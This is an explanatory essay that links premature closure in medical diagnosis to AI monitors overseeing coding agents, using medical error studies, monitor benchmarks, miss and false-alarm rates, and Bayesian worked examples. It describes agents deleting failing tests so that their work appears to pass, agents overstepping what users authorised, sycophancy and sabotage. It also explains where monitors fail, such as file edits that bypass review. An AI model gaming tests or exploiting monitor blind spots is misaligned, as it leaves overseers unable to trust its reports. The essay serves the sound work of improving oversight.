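# Premature closure in AI monitors and what differential diagnosis teaches about it

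## Premature closure in medicine and in AI monitors

Premature closure is the error of accepting an explanation as final before checking the reasonable alternatives. Medical researchers have studied it for decades as a cause of wrong diagnoses. The classic safeguard is differential diagnosis, which means listing the explanations that could account for a patient's findings and working to tell them apart. Companies now use AI monitors, which are models that read another model's outputs, reasoning or actions and judge whether something is wrong. A monitor can make the same error by settling on the first explanation that fits.

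*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a 44-year-old man who came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy showed vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system, and sent him home when he improved. He continued to feel well, but repeated scans showed the lesions growing. Meanwhile, his doctors had come to treat the provisional diagnosis as certain, the notes recorded it that way, and nobody reconsidered it. Four months after his first visit, he came back disoriented and struggling with language. A second biopsy showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

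Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, to make a program pass its automated tests. One test keeps failing. The agent deletes it, says the test was obsolete, and reports that everything passes. A monitor reads the transcript, accepts that explanation, and returns a verdict of benign. The verdict may be right, since programmers do delete tests for features that no longer exist. But the monitor has not checked whether the feature is still there, or whether the test failed because the agent's own code was broken. This example is invented, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, describes agents that reasoned they should not disable tests and then did so anyway.

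### Four errors that are easy to confuse

Premature closure often occurs with anchoring, confirmation bias and search satisficing ("satisficing" means settling for what is good enough). All four can leave a wrong explanation uncorrected, but they act at different stages of the work.

| Error | What goes wrong | In the brain-tumour case | In the deleted-test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | Accepting an explanation as final before anyone has checked reasonable alternatives | The doctors treat vasculitis as settled without having ruled out a tumour | The monitor returns "benign" without checking whether the feature still exists |
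| Anchoring | Staying too close to a first impression or first value when later evidence arrives | New scans show the lesions growing, and the doctors barely revise their view | A later log shows the feature crashing, and the monitor's suspicion score hardly rises |
| Confirmation bias | Seeking or reading evidence in a way that favours the explanation already held | The doctors count improvement on steroids as support for vasculitis, although steroids also relieve swelling around tumours | The monitor looks for signs that the test was old and ignores signs that someone had recently updated it |
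| Search satisficing | Ending the search for evidence once one plausible finding or explanation has turned up | A pathologist finds inflamed vessels and examines no more tissue | The monitor finds the note about the obsolete test and never reads the agent's next edit |

Newman-Toker himself attributes the error in the tumour case to premature closure followed by anchoring, and he thinks the team gave too much weight to the response to treatment. The pathologist who stops looking and everything in the right-hand column are illustrations.

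Search satisficing concerns how much evidence someone gathers, while premature closure concerns what they conclude from it. A monitor can read every line of a transcript and still close prematurely if it never considers what else could explain the deletion. It can also consider several explanations and still anchor, by revising its estimate too little after reading a damaging log entry. Clinicians sometimes blur these terms. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco, defines anchoring and premature closure separately but gives them one row in its table of biases. The two overlap because a doctor who regards the matter as closed has little reason to take new evidence seriously. The difference still matters when designing a remedy, because asking a monitor for alternatives at the start does not by itself make it revise its estimate later.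 Researchers also dispute whether such labels explain errors or only name them in hindsight.

### How common the error is in medicine

The ranking that made premature closure prominent comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), a study of 100 cases of known diagnostic error involving internists. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the earlier diagnosis, hospital quality-assurance work and voluntary reports. The researchers reviewed the records for each case and, where possible, interviewed the clinicians. Ninety cases involved injury, and 33 patients died.

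The researchers sorted the causes into no-fault factors (such as an illness that presents atypically), system-related factors (such as poor communication or inefficient procedures), and cognitive factors. Seven cases had only no-fault causes. The researchers counted 548 system-related or cognitive factors in the other 93, nearly six per case. System-related factors contributed to 65 of the hundred cases and cognitive factors to 74, so 46 cases had both.

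Most of the cognitive factors involved faulty synthesis, which covers how a doctor puts information together and verifies the result. The most common cause was premature closure, which Graber and colleagues define as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. AI models already know a lot, and if monitors fail the way these doctors did, more knowledge will not be enough to fix them.

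*Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, an international study that drew on physicians' own reflections, gives the ranking some support, since it also found premature closure among the most common categories. But known errors cannot show how often doctors stop at their first explanation and are right, which is presumably very common. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, and Newman-Toker warns that hindsight can bias such judgements.

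Measuring how often diagnostic errors occur requires a broader sample of patients. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed, in random order, the records of 347 people admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022. They defined a diagnostic error as a missed opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis. Fifty-two patients, or 15%, had at least one error (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%), and 43 of them were harmed. In 40 of the 52 cases, the doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all, and in 26 they had put too much weight on a competing or coexisting diagnosis. One patient had a red, swollen leg with bleeding blisters, which the doctors diagnosed as erysipelas, a skin infection. When the patient got worse overnight, they suspected a blood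 clot in the lung. By morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue.

Not all of the 40 cases are premature closure, since a doctor can also fail to consider a disease through lack of knowledge. The 15% is also less certain than it looks, because the two reviewers independently agreed on an error in only 18 patients, and most of the rest came from discussing cases on which they had first disagreed. Marx and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 5% to 23% for inpatients and 5% to 13% for outpatients. These estimates vary partly because studies define diagnostic error differently. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists five widely used definitions and notes that the variety makes rates hard to compare.

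### What monitors and self-checks do

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes a setup in which a monitor reads transcripts of an agent's actions and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. By November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn were calling monitors the main oversight of agents that AI developers run internally (*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, 2026). They added that developers often build the monitors from their own models.

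Companies give their monitors different information. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor reads each session after it has ended, including the agent's tool use and internal reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that allows or blocks actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, before they take place. This monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands it wants to run), but not the agent's own prose or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not talk the monitor into a bad decision. Putting the prose and results back in made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

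Under this design, the monitor never reads the agent's remark that the deleted test was obsolete, so it cannot close prematurely on that explanation unless the agent repeats it in a command. But the monitor also loses a way to check the claim. If the agent searched the program and found the feature gone, the monitor sees the search but not the results. In the version Anthropic describes, edits to files inside the project also skip the monitor, because users can review them later in the version history. If the agent removed the test with an ordinary edit, the monitor would not review the deletion.

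A self-check is a model's judgement of its own output or action. The coding agent makes one when it reviews its work and decides that the task is complete. It does this in the same context that led to the deletion, which already contains its description of the test as obsolete. A developer can instead give a separate monitor different evidence and instructions. Companies use self-checks inside longer automated jobs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions a team at Adobe whose agent loop builds and verifies pricing and promotional web pages before engineers review the finished changes.

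The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Claude Code's monitor first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same monitor rereads the same input and reasons in writing before it decides. It does not review actions that it didn't flag the first time.

### Miss rates and false alarm rates

Two numbers describe how well a monitor does against cases whose true label is known:

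- miss rate = misbehaviour passed as benign ÷ all misbehaviour
- false alarm rate = benign behaviour flagged ÷ all benign behaviour

A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of one, so neither number means much alone. Measuring the miss rate also requires a set of known misbehaviour. Tarre reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged everything employees had reported. This is reassuring, but it is not a miss rate because it leaves out any misbehaviour the employees failed to notice.

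Anthropic has published the false-alarm and miss rates for Claude Code's monitor. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, and misses on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent went too far while trying to be helpful. The quick decision alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the written second look cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the data would fit a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

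People approving commands by hand may well do worse than the monitor. In a later experiment, Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, the company made the monitor the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans.

A wider comparison comes from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, who tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source. Their benchmark, published in January 2026, has 3,010 samples in 1,505 pairs. Each pair sets a misbehaving response beside a benign one to the same task, which makes it hard for a monitor to score well by reacting to the task alone. The samples cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

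- Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples), such as insecure code or compliance with a harmful request.
- Sycophancy and bias (962 samples), where a hint in the prompt pulls a model away from the right answer. The researchers kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted wrong answer with it.
- Specification gaming (876 samples), where a model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task. Deleting an inconvenient test belongs here.

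Miss rates ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. That correlation accounts for less than a third of the variation between models, and some monitors were worse than others on both counts. Monitors caught safety violations most easily. They often missed sycophancy but raised few false alarms about it. Specification gaming fell in between, with large differences between models.

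Yang and colleagues also tried making the monitors work harder for a verdict. In the direct format a monitor returned only true or false. In the evidence format it also had to name the kind of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the passages that showed it. They report overall figures for four representative models:

| Monitor | Miss rate, direct | Miss rate, with evidence | False alarm rate, direct | False alarm rate, with evidence |
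|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Every monitor missed less, but three of the four also raised many more false alarms, even though the prompt told them to be conservative and to pass a response when the evidence was insufficient. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, raised slightly fewer. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting mainly moves a monitor along the trade-off between misses and false alarms. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and most were cheap to run, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to the best monitors of late 2026.

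Training produced larger gains, but they did not carry over reliably to other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers assembled 153,581 training samples and trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on different parts of them. After training on insecure code, the model's miss rate on new examples of insecure code fell from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false alarm rate of 0.03, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 0.86. After training on the full set, which contained no specification gaming, its miss rate on specification gaming was 0.70, compared with 0.49 for the untrained model. Training on sycophancy examples instead led to few misses almost everywhere, but false alarm rates between 0.64 and 0.93.

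After insecure-code training, a larger version, Qwen3-8B, had a miss rate of 0.90 on specification gaming in code, up from 0.43, while its false alarm rate fell from 0.47 to 0.01. It now rarely flagged anything on those tasks, whether or not there was misbehaviour, but it still caught about two-thirds of the safety violations in question answering.

A miss rate does not show why a monitor missed, so it is not enough to identify premature closure. Suppose a monitor passes the deleted test as benign. It may never have received the edit, or may not have treated deleting a test as misbehaviour. It may have weighed a cover-up against a routine clean-up and picked the wrong one, which is bad judgement after a proper comparison. Or it may have accepted "obsolete" as the explanation without considering any other. Only the last is premature closure, but each counts as one miss. Graber and colleagues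 could identify premature closure in doctors because they had case records and interviews, whereas a monitor that returns only true or false leaves nothing comparable to examine.

Anthropic reviewed missed cases and found a pattern that looks a good deal like premature closure. In most of the misses it examined, the monitor had correctly recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code. It then found what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence" and did not check whether the approval covered that action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated this as consent to the forced overwrite. If the misses all came from the 52 test actions, this finding rests on about nine cases. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the monitor's instructions, but found no change that did more good than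 harm.

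## When to stop looking for another explanation

Doctors have to stop testing at some point, because tests take time and money, some injure patients, and no amount of testing makes a diagnosis certain. Kassirer argued in *Our stubborn quest for diagnostic certainty* (1989) that doctors order too many tests because uncertainty makes them uncomfortable. Bobbio revisited the essay in *In praise of “Our stubborn quest for diagnostic certainty”* (2019) and added other causes, such as pressure from relatives, defensive medicine and financial incentives. Similarly, a monitor could always open another file or rerun another test, but each check uses computing time and may hold up the agent.

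The outcome of a case is a poor guide to whether someone stopped too soon. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight case workups and pick out the cognitive biases from a list. The ending implied that the diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They hardly agreed on which biases were present.

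A better standard uses only what someone could have known at the time. A stop is premature if a further check was available, could have changed the decision, and was worth its drawbacks. Whether a doctor stopped too soon therefore doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis was right. The standard also helps define a "reasonable" alternative in the definition of premature closure as one probable or dangerous enough to justify a check. To apply the standard, a doctor or monitor needs the probability of each explanation, how far new evidence should change it, and how probable an explanation must be to justify action.

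### Bayes' rule and likelihood ratios

The prior probability of an explanation is its probability before considering a particular finding. For a disease, a good starting point is how common it is among similar patients. The likelihood of a finding is how probable that finding would be if the explanation were true. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one explanation divided by the likelihood under another. If the ratio is 1, the finding doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

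Bayes' rule combines these quantities. For two explanations it is short:

- odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

With more than two explanations, each one's new probability is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all the explanations so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people gives about one true positive and 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has only a 2% chance of having the disease. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American primary-care practitioners, most of them doctors, to estimate this chance, and the median answer was 95%.

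The same survey described realistic patients and asked for the probability of disease before and after a test. The two answers together give the likelihood ratio each practitioner had in effect used, which separates a bad prior from badly weighed evidence. In the pneumonia case, practitioners started at a median of 80%, though the evidence supported 25% to 42%. A clear chest X-ray should cut the odds of pneumonia to about a third, and the median practitioner cut them by about that much. But because practitioners had started too high, they ended at 50%, when the right answer was between 10% and 19%. With breast cancer, they also weighed the evidence badly. A clear mammogram should cut the odds to a quarter or less, but the median ratio was 1.0, as if the result carried no information. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a later survey of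 414 doctors in Istanbul, found overestimates in all six of its scenarios.

### How probable is probable enough

Whether to act on a diagnosis depends on more than its probability. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with lung cancer. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor wants to be nearly certain of cancer before starting it.

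Pauker and Kassirer turned this intuition into a formula in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). For a monitor, let *p* be the probability of misbehaviour, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Passing the action costs *p* × *M* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. The two are equal when

- *p* = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Above that threshold, flagging does less expected harm than not flagging. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The formula is the same, with *B* replacing the harm from a miss and *H* replacing the harm from a false alarm.

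If a test is available, two thresholds replace the single one, and the result can change the decision only when the probability of disease lies between them. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the disease would be too improbable to treat even after a positive result. Above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, it would be probable enough to treat even after a negative result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) adds that a test that is itself costly or harmful may not be worth doing when the probability barely exceeds the testing threshold.

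Their review shows how much these thresholds can vary. In one study, South African researchers presented clinicians with hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis, and inferred the thresholds from the clinicians' choices. For an unstable inpatient, the choices implied treating at a probability of 3.4%, and using a standard rapid test between 0.08% and 23%. For a stable inpatient, they implied treating at 79.6%, and testing between 8.2% and 97%. So at a 5% probability of tuberculosis, stopping without a test would be premature for the unstable patient but sensible for the stable one.

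Clinicians may choose poor thresholds when they rely on intuition. For one form of tuberculosis, calculations from expected harms and benefits put the treatment threshold at about 2% to 3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. They add that the formula may omit things that matter to clinicians, such as pressure on scarce resources.

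Some errors do more harm than others in monitoring too. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tests models as gatekeepers for AI agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses. If the gatekeeper misses a violation, the agent acts outside its permitted scope. A false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person for approval, although too many false alarms can tire people into approving carelessly.

### The deleted test in numbers

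Return to the coding agent that deleted a failing test and called it obsolete. Every probability and cost in this example is invented. The monitor considers three explanations:

- Benign clean-up: the feature is gone and the test really is obsolete.
- Environment fault: something in the testing set-up is broken, and the agent mistakes the failure for a sign that the test is out of date.
- Gaming: the agent deletes the test so that its work will appear to pass.

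The monitor has the agent's note that the test was obsolete. It also has the file history, which it has to open, and which shows that the user added the test yesterday.

| | Benign clean-up | Environment fault | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood of the note | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the note | 94.9% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Likelihood of the history | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
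| Probability after the history | 52.2% | 15.2% | 32.6% |

For gaming, the prior times the likelihood is 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018. The products for all three explanations add up to 0.759, so the probability of gaming is 0.018 ÷ 0.759, or about 2.4%. The note hardly separates gaming from a benign clean-up, because an agent that was gaming the task would probably write one too. The likelihood ratio of gaming to clean-up is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. The history is far stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.02, or 25, because users seldom add a test one day and want it removed the next.

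Now suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for flagging is then 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. The monitor should pass the deletion after reading the note but flag it after checking the history, so one further check reverses the decision. Benign clean-up is still the most probable explanation, and the flag means only that gaming is now probable enough for someone to look.

But the monitor has to decide whether to open the history before seeing what it contains. On these numbers, it has a 3.6% chance of finding that the user added the test yesterday. Otherwise, the probability of gaming falls to about 1.2% and the monitor still passes the deletion. Passing the deletion on the note alone has an expected loss of 0.47 false alarms (2.4% × 20), while opening the history and acting on the result reduces that to 0.26. So the monitor should open the history if doing so adds a loss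 of less than about a fifth of a false alarm, which seems likely when a false alarm means interrupting a person.

If gaming is then taken off the list and everything else stays the same, benign clean-up comes out at about 77% and environment fault at 23% after both pieces of evidence. The monitor has read the most incriminating fact in the case and is still fairly confident that nothing is wrong. The result doesn't show that an explanation is missing, because the final division always makes the probabilities of the listed explanations add up to 1. How surprising the finding is also helps little, since the history had a 2.5% chance of turning out this way without gaming on the list and 3.6% with it, and both look like ordinary bad luck.

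Bayes' rule has no step for adding an explanation to the list. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) faced this problem in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, when they had language models play twenty questions about animals. No model can assign a probability to every animal, so each assigned probabilities only to the animals on a working list. The researchers had the models drop and add animals once per round, which they describe as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating.

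### Four separate faults

The example can go wrong in four ways, and in each of them the monitor passes the deletion.

| Fault | What the monitor does | Probability it gives to gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Missing explanation | Never considers gaming, and weighs the note and the history correctly between the other two explanations | None |
| Search ended early | Considers all three explanations but stops after the note | 2.4% |
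| Evidence misweighed | Opens the history, but thinks a day-old test is as likely in a benign clean-up as in gaming (0.5 instead of 0.02) | 2.4% |
| Verdict never reopened | Passes the deletion after the note, receives the history later and leaves the verdict alone | 2.4%, when the evidence now supports 33% |

A monitor that stops searching early or misses an explanation can easily close prematurely, because it accepts "benign" without having checked for gaming. It can also misweigh evidence because of anchoring or confirmation bias, or simply because it lacks information on how often users delete new tests. In the brain-tumour case, nobody reconsidered the diagnosis of vasculitis.

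A monitor that has left gaming off its list of explanations needs a longer list, because new evidence only moves probability between the explanations it already has. This fault may be common in medicine, judging by the late and missed diagnoses in the Swiss hospital study. If gaming was on the list all along but the monitor never opened the history, the remedy is to open it, since a longer list would not help.

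Misweighing can also mean either doing the arithmetic wrong or starting from the wrong likelihoods. Language models are already good at the arithmetic under the right conditions. In another test, Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, told the models how common each family was and how it affected every measurement, and compared the models' probabilities with an exact calculation. When models had to answer immediately, their probabilities soon became far from the exact ones. When newer models could reason first, most of the error disappeared, and the best of them identified proteins as well as the exact method did. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly by reasoning alone but came close to the correct probabilities once it could run code.

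Nobody tells a monitor how often an innocent agent deletes a day-old test, so it can calculate correctly and still give the evidence the wrong weight. A model that calculates well may also fail to take later evidence seriously. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models discounted weak late evidence when it contradicted a position based on stronger early signals.

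A wrong verdict can also involve no fault, and researchers disagree about how to tell whether there was one. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 written cases. Some cases contained a prominent detail that suggested the wrong disease, either at the beginning or at the end. Diagnostic accuracy was 27% without the detail, 17% when it came at the end and 11% when it came at the beginning. When it came at the beginning, the students also spent 0.44 seconds on each word instead of 0.49. The researchers take this as direct evidence of premature closure, though they concede confirmation bias could produce the same pattern.

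Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, replies that the students could not have known the detail was misleading. A program that applied Bayes' rule to the same findings would also have moved towards the wrong disease. This explains much of the drop in accuracy. It does not explain why accuracy would depend on whether the detail came early or late, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order, but that difference was not statistically significant.

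Both sides underestimate how hard it is to interpret the shorter reading time. A reader with good reason to think a case is nearly settled can sensibly read the rest faster. The students also had instructions to work as quickly as possible, and the researchers told them that first impressions are often correct. Showing that they stopped too soon would require knowing how useful the remaining text was to them when they sped up.

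### What the calculation leaves out

The verdict in the deleted-test example depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose gaming is ten times rarer, with a prior of 0.3%, and benign clean-up makes up the difference. The same two pieces of evidence then raise the probability of gaming to only 4.5%, just below the threshold, so the monitor should pass the deletion. How much worse a miss is than a false alarm matters as much. If it were only twice as bad, the threshold would be 33.3%, and the 32.6% probability of gaming under the original priors would fall just below it.

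Multiplying likelihoods also assumes that, under any given explanation, one finding does not make another more or less likely. This assumption often fails in transcripts. An agent that calls a test obsolete in a note may say so again in a code comment and in its final report. The repetitions add almost no evidence, because an agent that has made the claim once will probably repeat it whether or not it is true. If the monitor counts them as three independent findings, the probability of gaming falls from 2.4% to 1.4% only because the agent repeated itself.

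The threshold formula has a similar weakness. It treats the probability of a disease and the harm it does as separate quantities, but Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that they often are not. For example, doctors may diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the same event that treatment should prevent, and a calculation that includes this event in both the probability and the harm counts it twice. A monitor could make the same mistake by rating an action as more probably misbehaviour because the damage would be severe, and also lowering its threshold because of the severity. It would then flag too much.

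These problems make the exact figures unreliable. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption a verdict depends on. Here, the verdict depends heavily on how common gaming is.

### When stopping early is right

Most test deletions are probably benign. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study of six Java programs, in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. The paper's own study covers 114,134 pull requests (proposed code changes) that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower when a coding agent had taken part. These findings somewhat support a high prior for benign clean-up. But the pull request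 data leave out changes that reviewers rejected, where the worst deletions may be, and do not record why anyone deleted a test.

If the prior probability of gaming is 0.3%, the monitor is right to stop after the note. The probability of gaming is then about 0.24%, and even the most damning result from the file history could not raise it above the threshold. Opening the history would use resources without changing the decision. If the prior were 3%, stopping at the same point would be premature.

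Most flags are also false when misbehaviour is rare. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors put the probability of sabotage at 50% or higher for 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 benign ones. If those ratings count as flags, nearly two-thirds of the flags were correct. If only 1% of assignments were sabotaged and the auditors kept the same error rates, then in 10,000 assignments they would flag about 55 sabotaged ones and 3,435 benign ones, and only 1.6% of flags would be correct. The paper cautions that auditors might judge differently if they knew sabotage was that rare. This problem tends to be hard to see in benchmarks because they contain far more misbehaviour than real use does, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes.

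OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long-running agent and ask the user to take a closer look. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

The published error rates for Claude Code's monitor illustrate this trade. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager, again an invented figure. With the quick decision alone, about one flag in 90 would be right. After the written second look, about one flag in six would be right, but the monitor would miss more than twice as many overeager actions. Using the quick decision alone would add nearly 800 false alarms for each extra miss it prevented, so at this base rate the second look is worth having unless a miss is about 800 times as bad as a false alarm.

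## The list of candidate explanations

The deleted-test example took the monitor's list of explanations as given. Doctors have to build their own list, and they usually start before they have all the facts. They form a few hypotheses soon after hearing the complaint and use those to decide what to ask next. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka's *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) made this account of clinical reasoning well known. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a "hypothetico-deductive" model, in which clinicians test a diagnostic hypothesis before they adopt it.

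When a patient is short of breath, a doctor who thinks of heart failure will ask about swollen ankles, while one who thinks of a blood clot in the lung will ask about recent surgery and long flights. If nobody thinks of a clot, the flight may never come up. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies of this effect. General practitioners who generated several hypotheses early asked their patients more questions. Doctors who thought of a diagnosis late were less likely to arrive at it, even when supporting evidence kept coming in. People in such studies typically consider only about four diagnoses per case.

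The same probably holds for a monitor that can open files. If it considers only a benign clean-up and an environment fault, it will check whether the feature still exists and whether the testing set-up works, but it has no particular reason to look up who added the test and when.

### Giving students a list

One remedy is to hand people a longer list. Kämmer and colleagues tried this with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, all played by the same actor in short videos. The students could order any of 30 tests, in any order, and stop whenever they liked. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

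- Thirty controls gave only a final diagnosis.
- Thirty-one students wrote down every diagnosis they considered along the way and ranked them before choosing one.
- Twenty-nine students did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses in front of them. The list included the right diagnosis for three of each student's cases and lacked it for the other three.

The last group makes up two of the study's four conditions. The researchers warned these students that the list might not include the right diagnosis, and told them to write down any other diagnoses they thought of.

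| Condition | Right diagnosis in the student's own notes | Final diagnosis right | Confidence (10 to 100) | Tests ordered, of 30 | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No notes | 0.49 | 59 | 24.1 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 0.69 | 0.53 | 65 | 22.0 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.75 | 73 | 23.1 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without it | 0.66 | 0.43 | 68 | 23.4 | 4 min 20 s |

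Only the list with the right diagnosis clearly improved accuracy. Accuracy was four percentage points higher with the prompt and six points lower with the incomplete list, but either difference could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for case difficulty, the incomplete list's effect was consistent with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9. So the study doesn't establish that incomplete lists reduce accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a large reduction.

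The students' notes help locate the errors. In the prompted group, the right diagnosis was missing from the notes in 31% of cases. In roughly another 16%, students wrote it down but chose something else. The complete list reduced both kinds of error. Students given the incomplete list thought of the right diagnosis almost as often as the prompted group did, but when they thought of it, they chose it only about two-thirds of the time, compared with three-quarters in the prompted group. If that difference is real, an incomplete list harms diagnosis mainly by making the wrong diagnoses on it more attractive, and much less by stopping people from thinking of others.

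Both lists also raised confidence, by about ten points after adjustment. With the incomplete list, the students became more confident without becoming more accurate. A developer should therefore be wary of a monitor that works through a checklist and then reports high confidence in "benign", because it may have ruled out only the problems on the list.

No condition changed how many tests the students ordered or how relevant those tests were. Even if hypotheses steer the search for evidence, an extra one could change little here, because ordering a test had no downside except a little time, and the students ordered most of them anyway. An extra hypothesis might matter more to a monitor that can open only three log files out of a thousand.

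Shimizu and colleagues (2013) compared a list of diagnoses with a general debiasing checklist, which asks, for example, whether the doctor has taken a complete history. They gave 188 Japanese medical students five written cases. Each student named the three most likely diagnoses by intuition, then again after reading each checklist. Among students who read the debiasing checklist first, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 60% by intuition to 62% with that checklist and 67% with the list of diagnoses. Some of that gain could come from seeing the cases again, but students also saw them again with the debiasing checklist and barely improved.

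The gain came entirely from the hard cases. Checklists made the students less accurate on the easy ones, according to a review of such studies by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The review also found that most trials of general checklists showed no significant effect on accuracy.

Lists of diagnoses have a weaker record among qualified doctors. AHRQ cites a trial by Ely and Graber (2015) in which primary care physicians used them in real clinics, with no significant benefit. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of postgraduate trainees, found no significant difference either. A list can only help by reminding people of diagnoses they would otherwise have overlooked, and experienced doctors may overlook fewer. It is unclear which group an AI monitor resembles. Like an experienced doctor, a strong model could probably name every explanation in the next table if asked. But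 even if it knows that agents sometimes game tests, it might not think of that while reading a plausible note about an obsolete test.

### A differential for odd model behaviour

The table below lists seven explanations for a monitor to consider when an agent does something strange, using the deleted test as an example. The last column gives an observation that would favour each explanation over the others.

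| Explanation | In the deleted-test case | Observation that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | The user asked for passing tests and never said whether the agent could remove any | The deletions stop once the user says which instruction takes priority, with nothing else changed |
| Environment fault | A missing library makes the test fail whatever the code does | The test also fails on code known to be correct, and the deletions stop after someone repairs the set-up |
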